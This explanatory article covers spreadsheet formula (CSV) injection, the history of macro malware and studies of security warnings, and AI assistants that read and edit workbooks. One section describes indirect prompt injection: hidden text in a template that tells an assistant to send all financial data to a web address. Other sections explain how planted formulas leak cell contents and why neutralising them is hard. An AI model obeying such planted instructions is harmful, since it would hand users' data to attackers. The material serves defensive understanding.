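# Spreadsheet errors, formula injection and macro malware, and what they show about AI assistants in spreadsheets

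## What makes a spreadsheet both a document and a program?

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells that people use to store, calculate and present information. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, in 1979. Microsoft followed with Excel in 1985 and Google with Sheets in 2006. A spreadsheet file, or workbook, usually holds several grids, each on a sheet with its own tab. Organisations of every size keep budgets, payrolls, customer lists and research data in spreadsheets.

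A workbook looks like a document, and people print, email and read it like one. It is also a program, because some of its cells contain instructions that the computer carries out when someone opens the file or changes a number. Data and instructions sit in the same grid, which is why people who don't think of themselves as programmers can build a workbook. This arrangement has also let outsiders plant instructions in files that looked like plain data, and let honest users make mistakes that nobody noticed. AI assistants, which are language models, now read and edit these files for users too.

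### Values, formulas and recalculation

A cell holds either a value, such as a number, date or text, or a formula, which the program calculates instead of displaying as typed. Suppose cell B2 holds 40, B3 holds 60, and someone types =B2+B3 into B4. B4 then shows 100. If the user changes B2 to 50, B4 changes to 110, because the program tracks which cells each formula depends on and recalculates the formula when any of them changes. In a large financial model, thousands of formulas depend on one another, so editing one interest rate can change figures on a sheet the user is not looking at.

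Formulas can refer to cells on other sheets and in other workbooks, and some can fetch data from the internet. The IMPORTDATA function in Google Sheets loads a table from a web address, and WEBSERVICE in Excel for Windows contacts a web address and puts the reply in the cell. A formula can build that address from the contents of other cells, for example, to look up the exchange rate of whatever currency is in A1. The request can therefore send cell contents to whoever runs the website.

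Excel separates data from instructions by the characters in an entry, regardless of who wrote them or why. If a user types =10-4 into a cell, the cell shows 6, because the equals sign at the front makes the entry a formula. Without the equals sign, Excel usually turns 10-4 into a date, either 10 April or 4 October. To make the characters appear exactly as typed, the user has to format the cell as text first or put an apostrophe in front, which Excel hides.

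### CSV files and macros

That last point matters most for CSV files. A CSV file is plain text in which commas separate the values, and spreadsheet programs open it as a table. Banks, web shops and survey tools export their records as CSV because nearly any software can read it. The format has no colours, sheets or macros. It also cannot mark an entry as text or as a formula, so the program that opens the file has to work that out from the characters.

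Suppose a customer types =10-4 into the comment box of a web shop's order form. The shop's database stores the entry as harmless text. When an employee exports the month's orders as a CSV file and opens it in Excel, the comment column shows 6, because Excel has treated the customer's text as a formula and calculated it. Here the only damage is a lost comment. Formula injection, which security researchers described in 2014, works the same way, but an attacker chooses the formula for its effect.

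Macros can do much more than formulas. A macro is a program stored in or attached to a workbook, and it can act on the file and sometimes on the computer or account. Since 1993 people have written most Excel macros in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). An accounts department might use one to copy figures out of forty branch workbooks and email the summary. Since 2007 Excel has kept macros out of ordinary .xlsx workbooks and used .xlsm for files that contain them, so the file name is at least a hint that a workbook contains macros. Google's equivalent, Apps Script, runs on Google's servers and acts through the user's Google account.

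Active content is anything in a workbook that does something when the file opens or recalculates, including macros, links to other files and formulas that fetch data from the internet. *Use Claude for Excel*, Anthropic's help page for an AI assistant described below, lists a range of such functions, each linked to an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow an action before it happens. The list includes WEBSERVICE and IMPORTDATA, which retrieve online data, and DDE, an old Windows method for passing data between programs, which Anthropic classes as command execution. It also includes FOPEN and FWRITE, which open and write files on disk. They come from a macro language older than VBA, and few everyday Excel users will have come across them.

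### What a reader does not see

A person looking at a workbook sees only part of one sheet at a time. Each formula cell displays its result, and the formula appears when the user selects the cell. The author can hide rows, columns and whole sheets, and Excel has a setting that keeps a hidden sheet off the list of sheets a user can unhide. A filter hides rows until someone clears it. Comments may be collapsed to a small mark in the corner of a cell, and a cell with white text on a white background looks empty.

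People usually hide parts of a spreadsheet for ordinary reasons. Analysts hide sheets of intermediate calculations so that a manager sees only the results, and they filter a long list to work on one region. Hidden content is therefore not a sign of bad intent, which is part of why bad intent is hard to detect.

Hiding spreadsheet content from a reader does little to hide it from software. An .xlsx file is a compressed bundle of text files. It stores a cell's text separately from its colour, so a program that extracts the text gets the same characters whether they are black or white. A hidden sheet is an ordinary sheet with a setting beside its name that marks it as hidden. Excel's SUM function includes hidden and filtered-out rows, which regularly surprises people who expected a total of only the rows on the screen.

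Anthropic says its Excel assistant reads the open workbook, including its cells, formulas and tab structure. An assistant may not load every cell for every request, but a user who asks one to "summarise this workbook" may be giving it text that the user has never seen.

### Three kinds of AI assistant

Some assistants work as a function inside a cell. Google (2025) introduced one called AI. The user writes a request in plain words and can point to a range of cells. The function could, for example, sort customer messages into compliments, exchange requests and return requests, one row at a time. It returns only text. If the source cell changes, the old answer stays, marked as out of date, until the user refreshes it.

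Microsoft released its version, the COPILOT function, to beta testers, as announced in *What's New in Excel (August 2025)* (2025). According to The Daily Star's *Microsoft adds new AI-powered function in Excel* (2025), its answers updated automatically whenever the underlying data changed, like those of an ordinary formula. They were less dependable, though. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, used the function to list Australia's states, and the result included two territories. The function never left preview. Microsoft set a date for its removal in *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026), a notice to administrators, and directed users to the side pane.

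A side panel is a chat window next to the grid, from which the assistant reads and edits the open workbook. Microsoft's version, Agent Mode, is part of its Copilot line of AI products and was presented in *What's New in Excel (September 2025)* (2025). *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop* (2026), a post by a Microsoft employee under the name tmobrien, describes an assistant that takes a goal, plans steps, acts in the workbook and checks the outcome. Users can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the panel and the model may come from different companies.

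Investing.com reported on 27 October 2025, in *Claude expands financial services capabilities with Excel add-in* (2025), that Anthropic had begun testing its panel, Claude for Excel, with 1,000 users. OpenAI announced its panel in *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026). The panel links its answers to the cells it used and prompts the user for permission before it changes a workbook.

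In an autumn update, Google (2025) added tasks to its Gemini panel such as sorting, inserting rows and replacing a term throughout a sheet. Six months later, Google (2026) let the panel build entire spreadsheets from one request, after showing the user a plan to approve. To build them, the panel can draw on the user's files, emails and chats, and on the web.

These panels take in much more than the workbook. Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* describes a single conversation that runs through all four programs, so when a user opens an email attachment in Excel, the assistant already has the sender's message. But Anthropic lists macros and VBA among the things Claude for Excel cannot handle, although the panel does open .xlsm files, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* warns that its panel may not fully support macros.

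The remaining kind is an agent that works on files by writing and running code. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) describes giving its model Claude a private computer environment for this purpose. The user uploads data and downloads a finished workbook, and Excel need not be open. The announcement warns that the feature's internet access might put users' data at risk. Only paying customers had the feature at first, but Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* now lists free users as well.

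Anthropic's *Release notes* describe Cowork as bringing the abilities of the company's coding agent to other office work. Cowork first ran on the user's machine, inside an isolated virtual computer but with direct access to local files. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging it into ordinary Claude conversations. OpenAI is also blurring the boundary between panels and agents by letting Codex, its coding agent, work on an open Excel workbook through the side panel while using code and any local files the user provides.

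| Company | Product | Kind | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI function in Sheets | Cell function | Rollout from 25 June 2025 |
| Microsoft | COPILOT function in Excel | Cell function | Beta August 2025; removal set for 14 September 2026 |
| Anthropic | File creation in Claude | Agent using code | Preview 9 September 2025; all paid plans 21 October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Agent Mode in Excel | Side panel | Announced September 2025; web December 2025; Windows 27 January 2026 |
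| Anthropic | Claude for Excel | Side panel | Test with 1,000 users October 2025; wider beta 24 November 2025; later general release |
| Anthropic | Cowork | Agent using code | Preview 12 January 2026; general release 9 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for Excel | Side panel | Beta 5 March 2026; general release 5 May 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Side panel | Beta 22 April 2026; general release 5 May 2026 |
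| Google | Gemini building whole spreadsheets | Side panel | 22 April 2026, in the US and in English |

The number of people who use these tools on spreadsheets is harder to establish. The best public numbers are Microsoft's counts of paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a licence that covers Word, Outlook and other programs along with Excel. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reported 15 million seats for January 2026, compared with 450 million commercial subscribers, or one in thirty. By late July the count had passed 30 million, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (Law, 2026).

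A seat shows that an employer has paid, but it is little evidence that anyone has opened the panel in Excel. The count also excludes consumer subscriptions, as Foley points out. Some of the more recent growth is in usage-based billing. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that the number of Copilot customers paying that way rose by more than 75 percent in the quarter to September. That growth rate is given without a base number and is not specific to Excel.

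### When data becomes an instruction

An AI assistant takes instructions in ordinary language, so it can mistake text in a workbook for instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker types nothing to the assistant but places text in material it reads, and the assistant follows that text as if the user had written it. Anthropic gives the example of a template from an outside party that contains a hidden instruction to send all the financial data to a web address. The instruction could be in a cell, a formula or a comment. In its own tests, Anthropic found cases in which such text manipulated Claude.

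This closely resembles the web shop's comment column. In both cases, an outsider supplies what everyone takes to be data, an employee opens the file for an innocent reason, and software treats part of the data as an instruction. The outsider's instruction then runs with the employee's permissions.

Excel and a language model differ in how they distinguish instructions from data. Excel follows a fixed rule about characters, so putting an apostrophe in front of =10-4 reliably makes it text. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of the cells as one stream of text, and whether it follows an instruction in a cell depends on its training and the wording. No character placed in front of a sentence will reliably make the model treat it as data. An attacker can also plant an instruction in a workbook that has no formulas, macros or other active content.

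Anthropic advises people to use Claude for Excel only with spreadsheets they trust, and to avoid using it with downloaded templates, vendor files, collaborative documents and data imports. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because working with such files is one of the most common reasons to open a spreadsheet. Most of them involve untrusted data, meaning content written by someone the user has no reason to trust.

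Workbooks go wrong in three ways. The first is a planted instruction, which may be a formula or a sentence. The second is honest error. For example, a club treasurer writes a total that covers rows 2 to 40, adds five more members underneath, and reports the old sum to the committee. An AI assistant can make the same mistake. The third is misuse of a legitimate feature, where the software works as designed but someone uses it to do harm. For example, a malicious macro can delete files using the same powers that a useful macro needs to tidy them.

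The three problems call for different remedies. Checking catches errors. Planted instructions require a way to keep data from being treated as a command, and misuse requires limits on what a feature can do and who can turn it on. Real incidents often combine these problems, because a planted instruction usually does its damage through a legitimate feature. For example, a stranger's formula that sends a customer list to a website is a planted instruction, but the web function it uses is working normally.

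## How does formula injection work, and why does it persist?

The idea that a stranger's formula could leak a customer list goes back to *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities*, a blog post of 29 August 2014 by James Kettle, then with the security firm Context (Kettle, 2014). Kettle called the technique formula injection and illustrated it with an online shop. A customer enters a formula as the delivery address, and the spreadsheet program calculates it when an administrator opens an export of recent purchases.

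In Kettle's example, the result looks like an error message with a link for more information. When the administrator clicks it, the attacker's website opens, and the web address includes the contents of nearby cells, which could contain other customers' payment details.

The attacker needs a field whose contents end up in an export, and someone with more access, such as an administrator, who opens that export in a spreadsheet program. The attacker never sees the file and cannot choose when it is opened. The website works normally because the harm happens on the administrator's computer, which is probably one reason many website owners don't see it as their problem.

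Three years later, Mauer (2017) wrote in *The Absurdly Underestimated Dangers of CSV Injection* that the attack was possible in every application Mauer had seen that takes user input and lets administrators export it in bulk. Further research by Jake Miller found that the risk extends beyond people's desktops to web servers, according to PortSwigger's *Web servers are vulnerable to spreadsheet-based attacks, new research indicates*.

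### What a planted formula can do

OWASP's *CSV Injection*, a guidance page from a software security non-profit, lists three harms, one of which is that a formula exploits a flaw in the spreadsheet program and takes over the computer. Kettle's post described such a flaw in OpenOffice and LibreOffice, two free alternatives to Excel. Both supported DDE, an old Windows feature, and a DDE formula could start other software. In an ordinary spreadsheet the user saw a warning first, but in a CSV file the command ran before the warning appeared. Context reported the flaw on 9 July 2014. LibreOffice fixed it the next day and OpenOffice on 21 August.

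The next harm OWASP lists can occur without a flaw in the program if the user dismisses its warnings. Excel showed two warnings before a DDE formula could start another program, and both advised the user to click no if they did not trust the source of the file. But as Kettle pointed out, the administrator had just downloaded this file from their own website. The warnings were about the whole file, but the danger was in a single cell that a stranger had filled in. Attackers who used macros also relied on users dismissing warnings.

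The last harm is data exfiltration, from the sheet itself or from other open spreadsheets. Kettle's version needed a click, and Kettle named extraction without user interaction as a key improvement for further research. Karl, Bettels and colleagues (2025) examined progress towards this in *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities*, a conference paper that reuses Kettle's title. Formulas that load an image can leak cell contents, just as formulas that fetch online data can. In most of the programs they tested, a formula can also join a range of cells, so one request can leak the contents of many cells.

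The damage depends heavily on which program the administrator uses. Karl and colleagues found that formulas in a CSV file could make web requests in Excel, LibreOffice and OpenOffice, but not in Google Sheets, Zoho Sheets, Apple Numbers, OnlyOffice or Airtable. The formulas could run commands on the computer only in the desktop version of Excel on Windows.

Y-Security's *Testing for CSV Injection* (2026), which reproduces a chapter of OWASP's testing guide, adds that an injected formula can manipulate the figures in a spreadsheet. For example, a supplier could submit a bid as a formula that changes with the other bids in the file. This requires no web request or command, so it would not trigger a warning about external content.

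### How common the flaw is

MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues types of software weakness, added formula injection to its list as CWE-1236 in February 2020. The entry covers software that saves user-provided information to a CSV file without neutralising the parts that a spreadsheet program could interpret as a command. Vulnerability databases use the number to group individual cases.

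The totals depend on what each database includes. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File*, a public list named after MITRE's full title for the weakness, had 440 entries in October 2026. The list of the same name from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, had 419 in early September, up from 406 in its August copy. Both lists combine several sources and can include the same flaw twice. For example, GCVE's list includes a flaw in Actual, a personal finance app, both as a CVE record, the standard public entry for a vulnerability, and as an advisory from the code-hosting site GitHub. At least one entry is misfiled, since it describes a memory error unrelated to spreadsheets.

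vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File* counts each CVE record once and had 278 in November 2026. That is the better figure for distinct flaws, although it misses advisories that have no CVE number. None of these totals says how many websites are vulnerable. OWASP notes that quite a few bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, explicitly exclude this one, so many cases probably never get a record.

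Karl and colleagues tried to measure prevalence directly. Their tool, CSVScan, works out what data users can put into an application's database and then traces whether that data reaches a CSV export. They started with 156 open-source Java repositories and ended up with 45 applications that the tool could analyse. Eight of these had a path from user input to an export. Four were vulnerable in realistic conditions, meaning an ordinary user could attack someone with more privileges. In some of the others, users could only enter a number, or everyone had the same role.

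Mauer's "just about every application" described applications that export user input in bulk. Only eight of the 45 did, and four of those eight were vulnerable, so the figure to compare with Mauer's claim is half, rather than four out of 45. Eight is a tiny sample, and it contains no commercial software.

The records from 2026 show how many kinds of data can end up in an export:

| Product | Where an attacker could plant the formula | Published | Listed by |
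|---|---|---|---|
| wger, fitness and gym software | A gym member's name | May 2026 | CIRCL |
| Kimai, time tracking | The name of a tag on a timesheet | May 2026 | GCVE |
| Spree, online shops | A customer's name or address | June 2026 | CIRCL |
| Poweradmin, internet domain administration | A username in the activity log | June 2026 | GCVE |
| Typebot, chatbot builder | An answer typed to the chatbot | August 2026 | vuln.today |
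| Snipe-IT, equipment tracking | The text a browser sends to identify itself | August 2026 | GCVE |
| OpenClaw, AI agent | A session label or a user's first message | September 2026 | GCVE |
| Coupa, company purchasing | The name of a tender event | November 2026 | vuln.today |

Every browser sends a short description of itself with each request, and Snipe-IT stored that description in its activity log. A user could change the description to a formula and wait for an administrator to export the log. This flaw is easy to overlook because the formula isn't entered in a form, so a developer who had cleaned every form field would still have missed it.

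Severity scores don't help much in comparing these flaws. Typebot's flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 and Actual's 4.6, although the basic fault in both is an export that leaves formulas active. A flaw in Dell's storage software scored 9.8. As vuln.today notes, that score assumes that no user has to do anything, but someone has to export the file and open it. The code then runs on that person's workstation, not on the storage server.

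### Evidence of real attacks

Attackers have used formulas in CSV files to install malware. In September 2018, Rascagneres, Ventura and colleagues at the security group Cisco Talos described a spam campaign that abused Excel's DDE feature to spread Adwind, a program for controlling other people's computers. Security Affairs reported that the files were in CSV or an old Excel template format and that about 75 percent of the targets were in Turkey.

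A later campaign used emails that claimed to be about a payment. WaterISAC's *Security Awareness* (2022), a bulletin for American water utilities, reported that the emails linked to pages where recipients downloaded a malicious CSV file. Opening the file in Excel and accepting two prompts installed BazarBackdoor, malware that gives attackers remote access and can lead to ransomware. The campaign had 102 victims in two days.

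According to Comparitech, Dutch police used a similar trick after taking over a dark-web drug market. They gave sellers a spreadsheet file that revealed their internet addresses, and 64 of them opened it. The sellers trusted the file because it came from a site they used, much as Kettle had predicted. But the police controlled the site, so they didn't need to plant anything through a form.

In all of these cases, whoever ran the operation wrote the entire file. There is very little evidence for the attack Kettle described, in which an outsider's entry passes through an innocent website's export. Of the 278 flaws that vuln.today counts, 95 have a public demonstration, but none is in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA also assessed four 2026 cases in GCVE's list, including Kimai and Poweradmin, and found either a demonstration or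 no exploitation in each.

Attacks may have happened even though the catalogue is empty. A planted formula leaves the website's logs looking normal, and an administrator who sees one odd cell in a long export may ignore it. Still, twelve years is a long time for a well-known attack to leave so little trace. Email is probably easier for most criminals, because they can choose the victim and the moment and don't need to find a vulnerable website first.

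### Who should fix it

Google does not treat formula injection as a bug in its products. Its *CSV formula injection*, a page for outside researchers who report vulnerabilities, argues that a CSV file is only text and that only some of the programs that open them calculate formulas, so the fix belongs in those programs. Google also says the risk from its own exports does not seriously affect its users.

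This argument is good but limited. The spreadsheet program turns text into a formula, so a fix there would cover exports from every website. A website's developers cannot know whether an exported file will end up in Excel, a database or a script that never calculates anything. Google's own spreadsheet program did not make web requests from an imported CSV file in the tests by Karl and colleagues.

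Other developers have reached the same conclusion with less explanation. The maintainer of phpLDAPadmin, a tool for managing directories of users, declined to fix a reported flaw. According to GCVE, the maintainer says the tool isn't meant to control what administrators store or to filter it on export. In the conference talk *Should We Care About Formula Injection?*, Turecek collected similar refusals and disputed them. One respondent called the problem an Excel flaw, and another said an attacker could do the same thing by emailing someone a malicious CSV file.

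Formula injection has two advantages for an attacker over emailing a malicious file. People have much less reason to suspect a report they have just downloaded from their own system than an attachment from a stranger. The planted formula also sits in the same file as the data the attacker wants, such as a customer list, which an emailed file would not contain.

Kettle holds the exporting website responsible, and MITRE also places the weakness in the export feature. The best argument for this view is that only the website can identify which entries came from strangers. A CSV file does not record that, so when Excel opens it, an attacker's formula looks the same as one the website included on purpose. Some systems include formulas to make Excel keep the leading zeros in a product code, for example. If Microsoft stopped Excel from calculating any formulas in CSV files, those exports would break.

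Spreadsheet makers have reduced the worst of the danger since 2014. According to an August 2025 advisory for UnoPim, a product catalogue system, in GCVE's list, Office 2021 and Microsoft 365 turn DDE off by default, so anyone testing the attack on those versions has to turn it back on first. Excel also warns about external data connections. CIRCL's record of the advisory for ActiveAdmin, a toolkit for building administration pages, includes a recommendation to leave formula evaluation off when importing a CSV file until someone has reviewed the file. That works in programs that offer the choice, but the user has to know why it matters.

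MITRE rates such protections in the spreadsheet program as having limited effectiveness, because they often depend on users opening files safely. It rates cleaning the export as moderately effective. Google is probably right that a complete fix would have to be made in the spreadsheet program, but Excel still calculates formulas in CSV files, and websites can clean their own exports today.

Each side's precautions give the other a reason not to act. DevExpress, which sells software components to developers, offers neutralising in its CSV export but leaves it off by default, partly because Excel already asks the user for permission. Karl and colleagues examined four Java libraries for reading and writing CSV files and found no protection against formulas in any of them. A developer who has never heard of formula injection will therefore usually produce a vulnerable export without making any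 obvious mistake.

### Why neutralising entries is hard

Neutralising an entry means changing it so that the spreadsheet program displays it as text. Kettle recommended adding an apostrophe to any entry that begins with an equals sign. But Excel and similar programs may also treat an entry as a formula if it begins with a plus sign, a minus sign or an @ sign. OWASP also lists the tab and carriage return characters, and Y-Security includes line feeds and the wide versions of these symbols used in East Asian text.

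A lot of legitimate data starts with these characters. A refund appears as a negative number, an international phone number begins with a plus sign, and a social media name begins with @. DevExpress's other reason for leaving the protection off is that encoding may alter negative numbers and legitimate text. If an export turns a refund of -250 into text, Excel's SUM function skips it, and the total comes out 250 too high with no error message. An exporter can leave numeric values alone and neutralise only free text, but this requires knowing what type of data each column holds.

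Nadel, a developer who published code for neutralising exports, warns in a comment that some spreadsheet programs show the added apostrophe and others hide it, so users may think someone has altered their data. Nadel concedes that the data has been altered and sees no way around it. The problem is worse when other software reads the file. A system that imports the customer list will store the apostrophe as part of the phone number, and may then fail to dial the number or match it with an existing record.

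Checking only the first character of what the user typed is also not enough. Commas and quotation marks have a special meaning in a CSV file, so if the exporter mishandles them, part of an entry can spill into a new cell and begin with a dangerous character. Putting quotation marks around every entry and doubling any inside it prevents this, but it doesn't stop formulas, because Excel removes the outer quotation marks before it decides what the cell contains. Actual's developers had handled commas and quotation marks, but their export was still vulnerable.

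Y-Security warns that a correctly neutralised CSV file can become unsafe again, because Excel may remove quotation marks or escape characters when someone saves and reopens it. An administrator could open a safe export, correct a spelling mistake, save it and forward it to a colleague, who then opens a file with an active formula. A tab added inside the quotation marks is more likely to survive this process, but it becomes part of the data and can cause problems in other software that imports the file. Y-Security concludes that no single method is safe for every spreadsheet program and every later use of the data, and MITRE likewise says there is no perfect solution.

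Specialist tools have also failed to stop formula injection. CSV-Safe, a library written to prevent the attack, did not filter out some dangerous characters before version 3.0.0, according to GCVE. In August 2026, vuln.today listed a flaw in exceljs-hardened, a spreadsheet library whose name suggests extra protection. The flaw let formulas through into CSV files.

If people will open a file only in a spreadsheet program, .xlsx is often a better export format than CSV. It records whether each cell holds text or a formula, so a name that begins with an equals sign can stay text without added characters. This protects only against formulas that arrive through the export, not those added later, for example by an AI assistant. The exporting software also has to store such text as text. Kimai exported to .xlsx, but the library that wrote its files turned any text beginning with an equals sign into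 a formula, so Excel calculated the planted tags. Kimai's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.54.0.

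## What did macro malware show about warnings and default settings?

There is little evidence of real formula injection attacks, but macro malware attacks have been recorded for thirty years. Over that time, Microsoft first asked users for permission to run macros, then kept most macros off, then let users enable them with one click, and finally removed that option for files from the internet. The results are probably the best evidence on whether warnings or default settings protect people better.

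### From Concept to Melissa

Concept, one of the first macro viruses, infected Word documents in 1995, and Laroux infected Excel workbooks in 1996. Macro viruses copied themselves between files, so people spread them by sharing their work. Szappanos (2014) describes macro viruses as the dominant malware of the late 1990s in *VBA is not dead!*

The best known macro virus was Melissa. According to HSToday's *An $80 Million Cyber Crime in 1999 Foreshadowed Modern Threats*, a programmer named David Lee Smith posted a Word document in an online newsgroup in March 1999 that he said contained passwords for paid adult websites. When someone opened it, the virus emailed the document to the first 50 names in that person's address book. TechTarget's *Melissa virus* cites an FBI count of more than 300 organisations whose email servers the virus overloaded. Damage estimates vary widely, from $80 million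 to nearly half a billion dollars.

Office 97 already had a yes-or-no question about whether to run macros, as Lagadec notes in *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence* (2019). The question was useful only if users could tell a good macro from a bad one. But most of Melissa's victims received the document from someone who had their address, and their only evidence about the macro was a familiar sender. Some had probably turned the question off, but those who saw it had little reason to answer no.

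### When most macros stayed off

From Office 2000 to Office 2003, Microsoft disabled unsigned macros by default. A digital signature identifies a macro's publisher and shows whether the code has changed since it was signed. When a user opened a workbook with a disabled macro in Excel 2003, a long technical message appeared, and clicking OK left the macro off. To run the macro, the user had to find the security settings and lower them.

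This default was based on the assumption that useful macros would come from publishers who signed them, but many came from colleagues who had never heard of signing. *How to Design Security Warning Messages to Protect Users* predicts that people who used these unsigned macros would eventually enable macros for every file to get rid of the message. Virus Bulletin's *Macro viruses make a return in targeted attacks* (2014) describes a Dutch government report that found macros enabled in many organisations, although then-current versions of Office disabled them by default.

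Even so, macro viruses declined slowly after 2001, and Szappanos considered them practically extinct in the five years before 2014. He mostly credits Microsoft's security improvements. The slow pace fits Lagadec's estimate that a change in Office took two to three years to reach most computers. But Lagadec also notes that attackers in this period preferred to exploit flaws in Office, and they may have dropped macros partly because these exploits could work without the user's permission.

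### Permission in one click

Office 2007 kept macros off but put a button to turn them on next to the warning. *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings* (Gutfleisch, Peiffer and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a step back from the earlier default, which allowed only signed macros. By Office 2010 the button was labelled "Enable Content", which many people would not connect with running a program.

Users could now see the document before deciding whether to enable its macros, so attackers could use its contents to persuade them to do so. Szappanos counted at least 75 variants of one new group of malware between late January and mid-2014. One file displayed a blurred transaction report, with an arrow pointing at the button that would supposedly make it readable. Others were presented as confidential. All the files Szappanos found in this campaign were Word documents, although the same code could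 have run in Excel.

The method spread quickly. In March 2016, Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reported that 98 percent of the threats aimed at Office in its business email service used macros. Microsoft was counting detections, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) found 1,370 malicious documents in another set of business data, but only 158 samples linked to a known software flaw.

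Emotet, the largest of these operations, was still sending hundreds of thousands of emails a day in late 2019, according to Lagadec. Its victims opened what looked like an invoice or a shipping notice and agreed to enable macros. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* explains that the group also rented its malware to other criminals, who used it to install ransomware and programs that steal banking details. Lagadec also traces two attacks that caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 to macros that someone had enabled.

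Oddly, attackers took until 2014 to exploit a button that appeared in 2007. Protected View, which Microsoft added in Office 2010, may partly explain the timing. It opens downloaded files read-only, in an isolated environment where macros and other active content don't run. That made flaws in Office harder to exploit, so persuading the user became more attractive. Protected View relies on people staying in it unless they trust the file, but anyone who wants to fill in a form or correct a figure has to leave it, even if they haven't thought about whether to trust the file.

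### How people respond to the warnings

Gutfleisch and colleagues tested the warnings in Office 2019 on 36 people, who thought they were helping to measure the speed of an Outlook plug-in. Each played an executive assistant and worked through 14 emails, some with macros attached. No task required a macro, but 23 of the 36 enabled at least one, and 17 enabled one from a phishing email, a message designed to trick them.

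Most participants had seen the warnings. Thirty-one said they noticed both the Protected View message and the macro message, but 26 saw no risk in the macro warning or did not understand it. Eleven said they had clicked out of habit. The two messages looked alike, each a yellow bar with a button, and users had to click the first to edit the file. One participant complained that the message looked more like a request than a warning.

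People with better computer skills were not measurably safer, although a sample of 36 could easily miss a modest difference. The participants were 38 or younger and came from the researchers' personal networks. They used a remote computer that was not their own, which may have made them less careful, but their briefing mentioned a recent security breach at the fictional company, which should have had the opposite effect.

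Warnings did better in a much larger experiment. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of one company, who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. A quarter of them did something dangerous at least once, either entering a password on a fake site or enabling macros in an attachment. The study does not separate the two. There were 2,994 dangerous actions among the third of employees who saw no warning, 998 among the third who saw a short warning above the email, and 893 among the third who saw a longer warning with reasons. The difference between the short and long warnings was not statistically significant.

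A warning can therefore prevent about two thirds of dangerous actions. The email warnings probably worked better than Office's macro warning because they marked particular emails as suspicious. Office's warning appeared on legitimate workbooks as well as malicious ones, so people who used macros at work learned that it was usually a false alarm. But the experiment probably overstates how well email warnings work, because every message that got a test warning was a phishing email. An ordinary filter also flags some legitimate messages, so employees would learn to discount its warnings too.

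Training is the usual alternative to changing the software, but here it made things worse. Lain and colleagues sent half of the employees to a page of voluntary training whenever they fell for a simulated email. That half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half. The researchers suggest that the training may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

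### Blocking macros by origin

Microsoft's next defence depended on where a file came from. Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to files from the internet and other untrusted places, and Office can check for it before running a macro. This relies on origin being a good guide to danger and on the label staying with the file. The label can be lost, for example when someone saves the file to a drive in the older FAT32 format, which cannot store it.

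From 2016, administrators could use the mark to block macros in files from the internet, with no button in the document to override the block. This setting protected only organisations whose administrators turned it on. Home users and many small businesses have no administrator.

On 7 February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would make this block the default. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) points out that macros were already technically blocked by default, but users could unblock them with one click. After the change, the message about a marked file offered only a "Learn More" button, which led to an article that explained the risks and how to unblock the file. To unblock it, the user had to save the file and remove the mark. Macros still ran if they were in a folder the organisation trusted or were signed by a publisher it trusted.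 The change applied only to the Windows versions of Excel, Word, PowerPoint, Access and Visio.

The rollout began on 12 April 2022, according to No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros with Mark*, a developer's blog post. By July Microsoft had started to undo it without an announcement. The company confirmed the reversal only in the comments under its February post, after a user asked whether something had changed. It cited user feedback and called the pause temporary. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* reported that the rollout resumed on 27 July, with clearer instructions for files kept on company servers. The slowest of Microsoft's business update schedules was due to get the block on 10 January 2023.

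### What happened to the attacks

The most quoted figures come from Proofpoint, an email security company that counts the attack campaigns it sees. Its *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reported that macro attachment use fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns using Windows shortcut files or container files, which pack other files inside them, rose by nearly 175 percent. Computer Weekly gives some of the underlying counts. Campaigns with VBA macros fell from just under 70 a month to about 21, and campaigns with shortcut files rose from fewer than ten to just over 70.

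These figures end too early to measure the block's effect. In June 2022 most business versions of Office did not have it yet, and Microsoft was about to withdraw it from the versions that did. Proofpoint attributes the shift to Microsoft's announcements, and professional criminals could plausibly have changed their methods before they had to. But the comparison is between two single months, and one large group can move the totals. For example, campaigns using Excel's older macro language jumped in March 2022, probably because Emotet was unusually active.

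Later data are more convincing. Proofpoint counted almost 700 campaigns with VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many with the older kind, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By early 2023, macros barely appeared in Proofpoint's data, which ran to March, CyberScoop reported. IBM's X-Force security team found 93 percent less spam with VBA macro documents in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after late March. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* also credits the block for a fall in the company's malware detections between 2021 and 2022.

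All three companies sell security products and count what their own systems catch, so none of these figures measures how many people were infected. Still, one company's counting method is unlikely to explain a fall this large in separate data sets. Office files can also carry attacks without macros, so the rise reported in ITPro's *Number of attacks using Microsoft Office files surges in 2023* does not necessarily contradict the fall. IBM found that the flaw attackers exploited most in 2023 spam was in Office's equation editor. Microsoft had fixed it in November 2017, but blocking macros does not protect computers that never installed the fix.

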